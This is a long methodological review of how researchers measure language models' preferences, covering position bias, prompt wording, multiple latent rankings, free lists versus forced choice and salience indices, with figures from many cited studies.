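These biases can also affect questions where the options have real content. Blumer and colleagues gave five models 200 pairs of baby names, each in both orders and 50 wordings, for 20,000 comparisons per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name 82% of the time, while the other four models did so between 51% and 57% of the time. A bias measured in one domain may not carry over to another, since Haiku chose the first option only 63% of the time when it compared numbers, and GPT-5 Mini favoured the second option when it compared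 fictional cities.

Swapping the options keeps these biases from helping one item more than another, because each item spends half its comparisons in each position. In the usual format "A" is always first, so swapping balances letter and position together. But averaging the two orders also makes preferences look weaker. Suppose that being first multiplies an option's odds of winning by 4.5, which would give 82% for two equally attractive names. The following rates result:

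| Win rate without position bias | When shown first | When shown second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 18% | 50% |
| 60% | 87% | 25% | 56% |
| 80% | 95% | 47% | 71% |
| 90% | 98% | 67% | 82% |

The better name still wins on average, so the ranking does not change. The distances between names are less reliable, and a model with a strong position bias will seem to have weaker preferences than one without it. Researchers can avoid this by including position as a separate term when they fit the scale. Blumer and colleagues do this in a regression that estimates how much each feature of a name contributes to winning.

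An average can also hide how many answers depend on presentation. Satla and Nagaraj asked GPT-4o 50 reasoning questions with known answers, then changed the labels on the options. It got 39 right both times but changed its answer on 11 questions, with five going from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. Repeating the original questions changed only four answers.

### Wording

Blumer and colleagues produced their 50 wordings by having a language model repeatedly paraphrase "Which of these two names do you prefer?" Some preferences appeared in every model they tested. The models chose the larger of two numbers between 70% and 79% of the time, and the name more popular among babies born in 2020 between 65% and 75% of the time. However, the strength of many preferences depended on the wording, and some wordings reversed the preference.

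When one paraphrase was used to ask which of the two the model "would put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered with the name that comes first in the alphabet. This is a reasonable reading of the question but has little to do with liking a name. The wording "Please identify your preferred option" also sometimes gave unusual results, for no obvious reason. Models tended to choose the first option more often when given a command than when asked a question. Wording affected some models more than others, and for Gemini 3 Flash its effect on choices of names and numbers was no larger than chance could explain.

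In a separate test, Blumer and colleagues measured consistency as the share of choices that contradict the best single ranking of the items. For numbers, 0.2% of choices contradicted the ranking when the wording was about putting one first, compared with a third when the question was "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" The model was presumably sorting the numbers in the first case and looking for a preference in the second, so the more consistent answers were weaker evidence of what it favoured. This weakens any argument that a model must have values because its choices form a consistent ranking.

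Averaging over wordings reduces the noise. For names, a majority vote across all 50 wordings left contradictions in 7% of choices, compared with 10% to 28% for nearly every wording alone. But the result still depends on which wordings the researcher includes. If the researcher had asked which name to put first in half of them, the resulting order would have been partly alphabetical.

Other surveys found much less sensitivity to wording. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and its smaller version in seven languages, with typing errors, and with different labels and phrasings, and the resulting scales correlated strongly. Jee and Shaw asked four models which film they preferred, which they liked more and which was closer to their taste. The rankings from these three wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 on average, about as well as rankings from repeated rounds with a single wording.

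The difference probably comes from the items being compared. A model prefers a kayak to an asteroid strike so strongly that no paraphrase will reverse the choice, and such pairs can keep a correlation high even if the choice changes in many close pairs. Two popular baby names are nearly equal in preference, so a small change in wording can decide between them. Favourites tend to be close in the same way, especially near the top of a ranking.

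Changing the meaning of a question can change how a model ranks even a varied set of items. When Jee and Shaw asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience, the correlation with the other rankings fell to about 0.3. Averaging these results with the rest would be a mistake, because this is a different question.

### Whether one scale is enough

Bradley–Terry and Thurstone scales assume that a model has a single ranking and departs from it at random. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven models with downloadable weights. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, whom a runaway car should kill, which American city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and every pair appeared in both orders and four wordings.

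If a model's choices come from one ranking and the noise is the same for every item, the higher-ranked item should win more often the further apart two items are in the ranking. For example, if octopus beats dog 60% of the time and dog beats cat 80% of the time, octopus should beat cat at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain in nearly every combination of model and task. The result held when Chawla and colleagues looked only at answers to prompts with the same wording and order, so averaging over wordings did not cause the inconsistency.

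The test doesn't rule out every single-ranking model, because a Thurstone scale with unequal variances, such as the one Mazeika and colleagues use, can also break the rule. High variance in one item moves all its results closer to an even split. Cycles are harder to reconcile with a single ranking. For example, gpt-oss-20b sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

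Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model has several rankings and draws on a different one from question to question. Suppose it uses each of these a third of the time:

- octopus, dog, cat
- dog, cat, octopus
- cat, octopus, dog

Octopus then beats dog in two thirds of comparisons, dog beats cat in two thirds, and cat beats octopus in two thirds. Each ranking is consistent, but the combined choices form a cycle. Majority voting can produce the same kind of cycle even when each voter's preferences are consistent.

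To test the idea, Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs, fitted rankings to the rest and predicted the hidden choices. In most cases, up to five rankings predicted these choices at least as well as one. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for city populations and jokes. Judging jokes is the closest of these tasks to naming favourites, so the evidence for several rankings is weakest on the task most relevant to this report.

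Extra rankings may also reflect confusion about a fact rather than competing tastes. This seems to be the case for DeepSeek-R1 14B, which placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its inferred rankings and 41st in its main one. Some models had only one ranking for some tasks. Gemma 4 31B had one for the moral dilemmas and about three for the jokes, while the older Gemma 3 12B had one for the jokes.

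Free lists might handle this problem better. Each list comes from one run, so it shows which items a model favours together, which separate paired answers don't show. A model with two sets of tastes might therefore produce two recognisable kinds of list. Chawla and colleagues collected only pairs, so this is an inference from how the methods work.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, question the coherence of models' choices in another way. They reason that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote three worse and three better variants of each, making a seven-step ladder. They then had models choose between each step and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed on a ladder and statement if its rate of choosing the ladder's outcome never fell as the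 outcome improved.

On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these sequences passed. The models understood the ladders well enough, since they picked the better of two steps about 97% of the time in direct comparisons. Ajayi and colleagues also dispute that coherence grows with scale. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 passed 41% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini passed 54%. Letting the models reason before answering raised these figures to 59% and 74%, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 80% to 71%.

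A single stray answer out of 20 can make a sequence fail this test, even if it rises at every other step. But a model that always chooses the fixed statement passes, because its rate stays at zero and so never falls. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest, at 80%, although its choices changed little from one step to the next. Across all the configurations, 77% of sequences passed a looser test for a general upward trend. The models respond to how good an outcome is, but less regularly than the low rate of cycles in Mazeika and colleagues' survey might suggest.

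### What forced choice can do that a list can't

Researchers often defend forced choice as a way around evasive answers. Jee and Shaw argue that companies train models to avoid open value judgements, and that a choice between two options reveals leanings the models would otherwise hedge. They take this argument from earlier work, and their own study has no open questions for comparison. Evasion seems to be a small problem for harmless favourites. The models in Harrington's and Schwitzgebel's studies named animals when asked openly, sometimes after a disclaimer.

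Evasion is a bigger obstacle when the options are unpleasant. When GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 could reply to the task pairs in free text, both often refused to choose between two tasks they ranked low. A forced-choice format, which allowed only the two options, produced an answer every time, so it recorded a preference even where the model would have said "neither". The broad pattern of likes and dislikes stayed the same, but some tasks' scores changed by more than sampling error would explain.

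A better argument for forced choice is that it can rank items that a model almost never names, such as the potatoes in Parikh's census. An item that a model includes in one list out of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of being absent from 100 lists, in which case it would score zero on both Smith's S and Sutrop's index. A few dozen paired questions could show whether the model chooses that item over its usual answers. Jee and Shaw's scale likewise scores each of the 200 films, however obscure.

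In a forced-choice survey, an obscure item's score may still reflect how well the model knows it. *Twenty Years Later*, a Brazilian film that critics admire, came near the bottom of the combined ranking, next to *The Angry Birds Movie*. Jee and Shaw used a film's number of votes on IMDb as a rough measure of its visibility. Films with more votes tended to score higher, even among films with similar ratings, release periods and types of success. Films with only critical acclaim scored slightly below films with both kinds of success before Jee and Shaw adjusted for visibility, and clearly above them afterwards. Forced choice therefore doesn't remove the influence of familiarity, which is also one of the main objections to using a salience index to measure preference.

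Forced choice can also reveal dislike, but only with a suitable reference point. An item missing from a favourites list scores zero whether the model dislikes it, feels neutral about it or failed to produce it. A Bradley–Terry scale ranks such items, but the model might still like the lowest-ranked one, just a little less than the others. Jee and Shaw acknowledge that their scale can't distinguish attraction to one film from aversion to the other.

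The task studies solve this by including the option to do nothing and setting its score at zero. The model would rather do nothing than a task that scores below zero. A neutral option is harder to find for animals or colours. A researcher could instead ask for a second free list, of the animals the model likes least, much as anthropologists have asked people to list what gods dislike. That would identify strong dislikes without a menu, but it would again miss anything the model doesn't name.

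### Who chooses the options

Good design can deal with most of the faults in these surveys. Swapping the order of the options offsets any bias towards a position, using several wordings keeps the result from depending on one phrase, and repeating questions reduces random variation. A researcher who suspects that the answers reflect several rankings can fit more than one. But none of these steps can produce a score for an item that the survey leaves out.

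Every survey described here has a limit of this kind. Blumer and colleagues took their baby names from the 100 most common female and the 100 most common male names in the American census, so a model couldn't choose a rare one. Jee and Shaw took their films from a critics' list and a list of box-office successes, so a cult film on neither list couldn't win.

Leaving out an item doesn't necessarily distort the comparison of those that remain. In the Bradley–Terry model, octopus is 1.5 times as strong as dog whether or not the survey includes otters. But a survey that offers only dogs and cats can show at most that the model prefers dogs to cats, not that its favourite animal is the dog.

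The menu also affects how similar two models appear. If half of a survey's 500 outcomes are plainly good and half plainly bad, two models that agree on this division but whose rankings within each half are unrelated would still have a rank correlation of 0.75. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' values are more alike, and Parikh reports nearly identical rankings on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard. Some of that agreement may come from items on which almost any capable model would agree. A menu of colours or baby names would leave more room for models to differ.

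Researchers can reduce the problem by first asking a model for a free list and then drawing the pairs from it, much as Weller and Romney recommended for studies of people. Blumer and colleagues did something like this for fictional cities, taking the names from a list of 200 that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written. However, a city's place in that list was related to how often it won. Pairs drawn this way include the model's favourites but omit whatever it didn't list. To find out whether a model dislikes spiders or just rarely mentions them, the researcher would still have to add spiders by hand.

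## What models name when asked openly, and how the wording changes it

An open question removes the bias of a menu of options, but its wording can still affect the answer. In tests, different models tend to give the same few answers to open questions, and a small change in wording can produce a different answer that is just as widely shared.

### One-word answers to neutral questions

The largest set of open answers comes from Parikh's census of 105 models, now in its third version. Ninety-five of its 96 prompts are requests for a member of a category, such as a cheese, a virtue or a car brand, and the other is "Pick a word." With up to eight runs per prompt, the census produced 78,348 usable answers.

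A program reduced each reply to one lower-case word, merged plurals and spelling variants, and counted exact matches. Earlier studies of similarity between models often used a numerical measure of closeness in meaning, which can class different answers as the same. Exact matching avoids that problem, so it also suits free lists.

| Request | Most common answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| a desert | Sahara | 99% |
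| a tree | oak | 95% |
| a tool | hammer | 95% |
| a flower | rose | 92% |
| any word | serendipity | 46% |
| a gemstone | diamond | 30% |
| a virtue | honesty | 23% |

In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total, and the median share for the top answer was 58%. The result for "Pick a word" may be the most surprising, because any English word would do. *Serendipity* accounted for 372 of the 816 answers, followed by *apple* with 44, and the models produced only 122 different words.

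*Serendipity* made up 49% of the answers given by the 87 models developed at the major American, Chinese and enterprise laboratories, compared with 28% for the other 18 models. Small or obscure models therefore do not explain how common the word is.

Models that avoid the top answer also tend to agree on the alternative. When a model named a condiment other than ketchup, it named mustard 91% of the time. Broccoli made up 83% of the vegetable answers other than carrot, and mango made up 77% of the fruit answers other than apple. If models listed five fruits each, the second might therefore be nearly as predictable as the first, but one-word answers can't confirm this.

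Parikh also scored how unusual each model's answers were. An answer's score is −log₂ of its share of the other models' answers, with a small adjustment for answers that no other model gave. An answer that makes up half of the other models' answers scores 1 bit, and one that makes up an eighth scores 3 bits. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average, at 1.00 bits, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest, at 5.30, so Phi-4's typical answer was about a twentieth as common among other models as Claude Opus 4.5's.

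A high score can come from scattered answers or from a steady but unusual choice. Claude Fable 5 departed from the common answers consistently, naming gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight runs. For a study of favourites, consistent departures are more interesting than scattered ones because they distinguish one model from another.

### How training narrows the answers

In the open models that Parikh tested, supervised fine-tuning produced the largest shift towards the shared answers. The table shows the share of each version's answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models.

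| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After training on preferred replies | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Some of the change from fine-tuning is just the model learning to answer at all. Parikh therefore also measured the probabilities that the models assigned to the panel's most common answers, about six per category, which doesn't require the model to produce a proper answer. The base models already ranked the panel's top answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In the largest OLMo model, fine-tuning left that figure at 68% but raised the top answer's average share of the probability from 0.44 to 0.58. This supports Fortier and colleagues' view that fine-tuning amplifies leanings the base model already has.

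*Serendipity* looks like an exception. The largest OLMo base model never produced it in 199 answers to "Pick a word", but after supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%. Later training stages reduced it to 7% and then 2%. The word occurs in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but in the examples that teach the model to use software tools, a made-up random-word generator returns it more often than any other word. Those examples are a plausible source of the habit, but Parikh has not tested whether removing them would remove it.

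Later training can also change many of the answers. Two DeepSeek models, V3-0324 and V3.2, descend from the same base model, yet their most frequent answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. A list of favourites is therefore evidence about one release of a model and may not hold for the next.

### Favourite animals

Questions about favourites produce similar agreement. In *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer* (2025), Schwitzgebel got the answer "octopus" in 37 of 40 runs, and the models usually gave the animal's intelligence as their reason.

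Octopus had a much smaller share in *AI loves octopuses*, partly because some of Harrington's 22 models answered quite differently. Grok 3 almost always answered tiger, Grok 4 Fast tended towards red pandas and otters, and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly refused to answer. Each model supplied about 4.5% of the replies, so Grok 3 alone was enough to make tiger the fourth most popular animal, with 4.8%. A pooled ranking can therefore make one model's usual answer look like a mild preference shared by all of them.

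Bears, sharks, horses and rabbits received no votes, and giraffes received one. Single answers can't show whether the models rank these animals just below the octopus or far below it. A free list could, at least for the animals that appear on it.

### Favourite, best and greatest

Harrington repeated the survey with other evaluative words in place of "favourite", and the answers changed substantially.

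| Wording | Replies | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| favourite animal | 2,486 | octopus 37%, dolphin 24%, dog 12% |
| best animal | 1,701 | dog 78% |
| most wonderful animal | 3,402 | octopus, dolphin and dog still the top three, with more rare choices such as axolotl (3.1%) and platypus (1.9%) |
| greatest animal | 1,008 | whale or blue whale over 40%, human 16% |
| most likeable animal | 1,323 | dog 94% |

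The same few animals keep coming up, and dogs beat cats under every wording. But the top animal changes from octopus to dog to whale, and octopus goes from first place under "favourite" to almost nothing under "most likeable". Harrington concludes that the models' preferences are largely consistent between prompts, but the ranking depends on which adjective the prompt uses.

The adjectives also differ in meaning. "Greatest" suggests size or achievement, which would explain the whales and humans, and "likeable" refers to how people in general see an animal. Harrington also added "do you think" to the questions, as in "What animal do you think is the greatest?", to make them more clearly questions of opinion. Dog fell by an average of 14 percentage points across the four adjectives, and dolphin rose by 8. Octopus rose by an average of 19 points for three of the adjectives and stayed at zero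 for "most likeable". Whales almost disappeared from the answers about greatness. Overall, the answers moved towards those for "favourite", as one would expect if the plain versions had sounded like questions of fact.

Harrington suggests that training models to be friendly and obedient also makes them favour friendly, obedient animals, which would explain why models named dogs. Harrington acknowledges that the answers to the favourites question are evidence against this, because about as many models leaned towards cats as towards dogs. A simpler explanation is that dogs are already associated in English with words like "best" and "likeable", as in "man's best friend". The survey can't distinguish between these two explanations.

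Something similar happens when models choose a topic of conversation. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, gave three Claude models three open prompts, 100 times each. One prompt said "Please feel free to talk about anything you want, any topic you like." The other two asked what the model would "most like to talk about or work on", one if it could select anything and the other if it had complete freedom. Another model then extracted five keywords from each reply.

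Under the first prompt, Claude Opus 4's most frequent keywords were *liminal* (31) and *spaces* (29), and *consciousness* was not in the top ten. *Consciousness* ranked first under the second prompt (74) and second under the third (49), behind *understanding* (84). Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned *consciousness* 25 times under the first prompt, and 80 and 79 times under the other two.

Tagliabue and Dung point out that "most like" asks for a ranking and "like" does not. The prompts differ by more than the word "most", because the first also invites the model to start talking, while the others ask what it would talk about. Even the two most similar wordings gave different results for one model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which mentioned AI 78 times when it "could select anything" and 39 times when it had "complete freedom".

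### The category word, the length limit and requests for the unusual

The word for the category can matter as much as the evaluative word. When asked to "name a gemstone", Parikh's models answered diamond (30%), sapphire (27%), ruby (21%) and emerald (14%). When Parikh asked for "a precious stone" instead, diamond's share rose to 88%. The second figure comes from a smaller panel of 44 models, but that is unlikely to explain the gap, because when most of the same 44 answered the gemstone prompt in July 2026, their top answer was sapphire.

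Models show no clear favorite when asked to name a "gemstone", but they are nearly unanimous when asked to name a "precious stone". A researcher could easily treat the two terms as interchangeable, use only one, and miss this difference.

Limiting answer length had little effect on most categories. Parikh dropped the instruction to reply with one word and took the first answer in each longer reply. Oak's share went from 94% to 95%, apple's from 83% to 84%, and rose's from 93% to 85%. The exception was people's names. Picasso led with 59% of the one-word answers to "Name a painter", but Vincent van Gogh led when models could write freely. A one-word limit favours people known by a single name, so a study of favourite painters, authors or films shouldn't use one.

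The limit also affects comparisons between models. Parikh ranked the models by how unusual their answers were, with and without the limit, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.58. The most popular answers changed less than the differences between models did.

When Parikh gave the 44-model panel the prompt "Name an unusual fruit", the new wording mostly replaced one stock answer with another. The models named 12 different fruits, up from four for the plain prompt, but durian made up 44% of answers and rambutan 34%. The prompt asked for rarity, so durian's lead doesn't show that it is the models' real preference once apples are excluded.

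### Earlier questions in the same conversation

Schwitzgebel also tested question order by starting 12 new conversations, three per model, with a question about the model's second-favourite animal. The models answered octopus in 11 of them. When then asked for their favourite, they named a crow, a raven or the crow family in eight conversations and octopus in only two.

The word "second" seems to have had almost no effect on the first answer. But once the models had named octopus as their second favourite, they had to choose a different animal as their favourite to stay consistent, and they usually named a corvid. The items in a list depend on earlier text in the same way.

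In the ten conversations where a model named octopus as its second favourite but not also as its favourite, Schwitzgebel asked whether it would have chosen octopus if asked for its favourite first. Every model said no or probably not. When he asked how often they would name octopus as their favourite, ChatGPT and Grok said zero or close to it, and Claude's estimates ranged from 2% to 25%. All three had originally answered octopus every time.

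Schwitzgebel considers a possible defence of the models. If each conversation creates a new respondent, the one that put octopus second might sincerely prefer crows. But then the accurate reply would have been that a different question would have created a different respondent, one that liked octopuses best, and none of the models gave that reply.

ChatGPT and Grok behaved the same way when the subject was ice cream, with mint chocolate chip in place of the octopus. The samples are small, but they suggest that each free list should come from a new conversation, with no earlier questions about the same domain. Asking the model how it usually answers cannot replace collecting these lists.

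The corvids also suggest an advantage of lists over single answers. They were not among the common answers in Harrington's survey, which allowed only one animal per reply. No one appears to have checked whether crows are often models' second choice after octopuses. If they are, a list of five favourites should show it, and an animal that regularly comes second would score well on Smith's S.

### System prompts and other hidden settings

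A system prompt can change a model's favourite, and researchers sometimes use one to do this. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes biasing a model towards an animal with a system prompt that begins "You absolutely love", followed by the animal's name.

The system prompts in commercial chat apps are less direct, but they may partly explain why octopus did so much better in Schwitzgebel's tests than in Harrington's. Schwitzgebel held ordinary chats, while Harrington used the programming interface, which normally adds no system prompt. In the comments on *AI loves octopuses*, Harrington suggests this difference as the main explanation for the corvids too. The two also tested different sets of models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the system prompt.

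A commenter on the same post ran informal tests on Kimi K2, a Chinese model, with 20 runs per condition. When asked the question with no added context, the model named cats 12 times and dogs 10 times, including two replies that named both. The commenter then wrote the question as a line of dialogue and had the model complete the reply of a character called Brad. It chose dogs in 18 of the 20 runs. When the character was called Kimi, in a slightly different setup, it chose cats in 17.

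The commenter also tried a leaked system prompt on the version of Kimi K2 trained to reason before answering. Given only the question, the model had named almost only cats and dogs. With the system prompt, its most frequent answers were mantis shrimp (5), otter (4) and red panda (3). Twenty runs are not enough to estimate the shares precisely, but the difference is too large to be chance.

Reasoning settings also matter. Twenty-five of Parikh's models let the user turn reasoning off, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with their default settings than with reasoning off. Researchers should record the system prompt, the reasoning setting and how they accessed the model, along with the question. If the aim is to describe what users of an app see, the test should include the app's own system prompt. Otherwise, a test without a system prompt is easier for others to reproduce.

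### The language of the question

In *One world, one opinion?*, Goethals and Rhue (2025) asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B questions such as "Who is the greatest artist?" in ten languages. The questions covered 15 roles, from poet to economist, and used five adjectives: greatest, most famous, most important, most impactful and most influential. Five runs of every combination gave 11,250 responses, which GPT-4o translated back into English. The models are now old, and the questions are about eminence rather than the model's own taste. But each response named 5.8 people on average, so the study is closer to free listing than the one-word studies are.

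The same names dominated in every language, with exceptions mainly in politics. Alan Turing appeared in 96% of the responses about computer scientists, and Adam Smith in 96% of those about economists. Newton was the most often named mathematician in all ten languages, and Shakespeare the most often named writer. Gandhi was the most often named political figure in most languages, but Mao Zedong came first in Russian and Chinese, and Nelson Mandela in Urdu and Bengali.

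The less common names varied more between languages. Questions in Urdu produced 918 different names, while questions in French produced 468. Languages with more similar vocabularies tended to produce more similar sets of names. A researcher who wants only the top item may need to ask in only one language in a domain such as science, but the rest of the list depends more on the language.

List length also depended on the language, which would be a problem for a salience index. Llama named 9.35 people per response in English and 1.42 in Arabic. A person who usually came fifth in the English answers would rarely appear in the Arabic ones, and so would seem less salient there even if the model's order was the same. Asking for a fixed number of names in every language would avoid this. Goethals and Rhue did not analyse the order of the names, so their results show only how often people were named.

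The adjective also affected how many different names the models gave. "Greatest" produced 1,098 and "most famous" 886, perhaps because there is more agreement about who is famous than about who is great. Claude's answers varied least across adjectives and languages.

Answers to questionnaires may depend less on language. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found correlations of at least 0.95 between models' scores on a standard values questionnaire in different languages. A questionnaire has the same items in every language, while an open question lets the model name different things in each. No study seems to have asked models for their favourite animals in different languages, so we can only guess how much a favourites list would change.

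### Averaging over many wordings

Since no single wording is neutral, it makes sense to use many and report how much the answers vary between them. Blumer and colleagues did this for forced choices with 50 paraphrases, and the same design suits free lists. The researcher writes the wordings before collecting any data, because someone who chooses them afterwards can select the ones that produce the result they want.

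One ready-made set of paraphrases comes from *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, which uses 50 questions about favourite animals that call for a one-word answer, including "What's your top animal pick?" and "Which single animal speaks to your soul?" The second shows how hard paraphrasing is, because it asks for a favourite in a sense, but the word "soul" might make answers such as wolves and eagles more likely.

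All the wordings have to measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this a formal requirement and says that the task, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method should also stay the same. By that standard, "best animal" is not a paraphrase of "favourite animal", so its results should be reported separately. "Gemstone" and "precious stone" are close enough in meaning to group together, even if the answers differ a lot.

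Other people can help judge whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, read their English paraphrases and removed three that changed the meaning. For the other languages, they asked annotators whether each set of questions was "asking the same thing". It also helps to have several models write the paraphrases, as in *Knowing But Not Doing*, so that the set doesn't reflect only one model's phrasing.

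The next step is to cross the wordings with runs, which means running every wording the same number of times. If W is the number of wordings and R the number of runs of each, the variance of an item's average score is

σw² / W + σr² / (W × R)

Here σw is the standard deviation between wordings and σr is the standard deviation between runs of one wording. If σw is 0.15 and σr is 0.30, a thousand runs of a single wording leave a standard error of about 0.15. Nearly all of that error comes from the choice of wording, and more runs of the same wording can't reduce that part. With the same number of runs split evenly across fifty wordings, the standard error is about 0.02.

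The size of σw for favourites is unknown, but a study of creative tasks gives some idea. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributed 36% of the variation in originality to the prompt, 41% to the choice of model and 11% to repeated sampling. It attributed only 4% of the variation in the number of ideas to the prompt, and 34% to sampling. Those prompts differed more than paraphrases do, so paraphrasing alone probably accounts for a smaller share.

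The researcher then calculates the salience index separately for each wording and averages the results. This gives the same Smith's S as pooling all the lists, as long as every wording has the same number of runs, but it does not give the same Sutrop's index. Suppose an animal is always first in ten-item lists under half of the wordings and always tenth under the other half. Its Sutrop's index is 1 for the first half and 0.1 for the second, which averages 0.55. Pooling the lists gives a mean position of 5.5 and an index of 0.18.

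Reports should give the spread across wordings alongside the average. In this invented example, a model lists five animals under each of four wordings, and the figures are Smith's S values.

| Wording | Octopus | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Which five animals do you like most? | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| List your five favourite animals. | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Which five animals are you fondest of? | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| What are your top five animals? | 0.25 | 0.85 |
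| Average | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Octopus has the highest average score, but its score ranges from 0.25 to 0.90 across wordings, and dog scores higher under the wording that uses "top". That word may have led the model to answer by merit or popularity. Excluding that wording after seeing the results would raise octopus's average to 0.85, so it is more honest to keep it in the main figure and report the average without it as a check.

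Averaging across wordings reduces the random differences between them. It doesn't remove the effects of the system prompt, model version or temperature if these stay the same throughout. The researcher has to vary these settings and report each result to learn how much they matter.

### Open questions and forced choices compared

Open questions avoid some of the largest effects of presentation. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested four families of models on multiple-choice questions about facts and opinions. They measured consistency as the share of versions of a question that received the model's most common answer. For opinions, consistency was 0.33 when they reordered the options, 0.74 when they changed the layout, 0.77 when they changed the labels and 0.89 when they paraphrased the question. A free list has no options to reorder or relabel,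 so only changes of layout and wording remain.

That doesn't mean open questions are less sensitive to the wording itself. Kamal and colleagues didn't test open answers, and Parikh's gemstone results show that a near-synonym can change those answers considerably. Moore and colleagues compared open and multiple-choice answers to the same questions about contested and uncontested topics, using models from 2024 or earlier. Most of the models were somewhat less consistent across related questions on a topic when they answered openly. For two of them, multiple-choice answers were 27% and 57% more consistent, but Llama 2 was more consistent when it answered openly. Some of the inconsistency may come from the scoring, since another model judged whether each open answer supported or opposed the topic.

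Two other studies from 2024 found that the format changes the answer. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) gave models a well-known political questionnaire. The models answered differently when they didn't have to pick an option, and differently again when the questions were fully open. *LLM Tropes* (Wright, Arora and colleagues, 2024) put the same questionnaire's 62 statements to six models with 420 variations of the prompt, and also found differences between closed and open answers. Both studies covered political opinions. No published study seems to compare how much wording changes closed and open answers about the same favourites.

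Raw consistency figures from open and forced-choice questions wouldn't be comparable, because two random answers to "cats or dogs?" agree half the time, while two random picks from 20 animals agree once in 20. A fair test would rank the same ten animals in both formats, using Smith's S for each of 50 wordings of an open question and paired choices for each of 50 wordings of a forced one. The format whose rankings correlated better across wordings would be less sensitive to wording.

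## Whether being named early means being favoured

People and models can name something first for reasons other than liking it, so a salience score does not by itself measure preference, even if it holds across fifty wordings. A person listing animals may say "dog" first and still like cats better.

### Five reasons an item comes early

Respondents can name something early because they have often come across it or its name. A cat lover may say "dog" first because they live on a street where people walk dogs all day. Language models learn mostly from text, so for them frequency is mainly how often a word occurs in the training data.

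Typicality is how good an example of its category something is. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, so someone who prefers penguins may still start a list of birds with "robin". Typicality also differs from frequency, since many people eat chicken every week but few would pick a chicken to show a child what a bird is.

Familiarity is how well the respondent knows the thing itself. A pest controller who handles rats all day might list them early without being fond of them.

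The previous item matters too. "Lion" makes "hyena" easier to recall, even for someone who can't stand hyenas.

Liking an item can also move it up a person's list, but a favourite can still come late or be left out. Someone whose favourite animal is the okapi could easily name ten others before remembering it.

These influences usually overlap, since people tend to see more of what they like and to know it better, but the overlap can be small for some items. Gatewood (1983), in *Loose Talk*, asked 40 American students to list all the kinds of tree they could think of, then mark those they would recognise if they saw them growing. The average list had 17 kinds, and the students said they could recognise only about half of them. Orange trees appeared on 27 lists, but only four students thought they could recognise one, compared with 31 for pine, which appeared on 34 lists.

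The instructions explain some of this gap, because students could not count a fruit tree if they needed to see the fruit. They also lived in the eastern United States, where few would have walked past an orange tree. But they could still list orange trees, because they knew the word and knew that oranges grow on trees.

The gap between listing things and recognising them depends on the domain. In Gatewood's later study of 54 students, *Familiarity, vocabulary size, and recognition ability in four semantic domains*, the students claimed to recognise 99% of the hand tools they listed, 94% of the musical instruments, 79% of the fabrics and 59% of the trees. Students who were more familiar with a domain also tended to write longer lists.

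Gatewood calls the students' knowledge of many trees purely semantic, meaning they had learned it through words and could not connect it to a real tree. A model trained only on text has only this kind of knowledge, so its lists can't show familiarity in the pest controller's sense. Neither study asked which trees the students liked.

### The argument from lists to preferences

The case for using a salience index to measure preference has two premises and a conclusion:

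1. The items that a respondent names early and often are the ones that come to mind most easily.
2. When the question asks for favourites, the items that come to mind most easily are the ones the respondent favours.
3. A salience index calculated from favourites lists therefore measures what the respondent favours.

An item that a model often names first is, almost by definition, one that it recalls easily, because ease of recall in a model means little more than a high probability of being written at that point. If a model opens 60 of 100 lists with octopus, the best estimate of the probability that it will open the next list that way is 0.6. Later items are harder to interpret because their probabilities depend on what the model has already written.

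The order of a favourites list may also come from comparing the items. A person can think of dogs first, then octopuses, decide that octopuses are better and write them at the top. A model that reasons before answering can also write out several candidates and then rank them. Being named early would then be weaker evidence that an item came to mind first, but stronger evidence that it is favoured, because the order would be a ranking. The researcher can encourage this by asking for the list in order of preference, but that makes the task less spontaneous.

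### How one item leads to the next

People who list animals tend to name them in clusters, such as several farm animals followed by several sea animals. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, compare this to an animal that feeds in one patch until the food runs low and then looks for another. Earlier studies fit this comparison, finding that people pause longer when they switch to a new cluster and that reading a word such as "river" helps them retrieve "crocodile".

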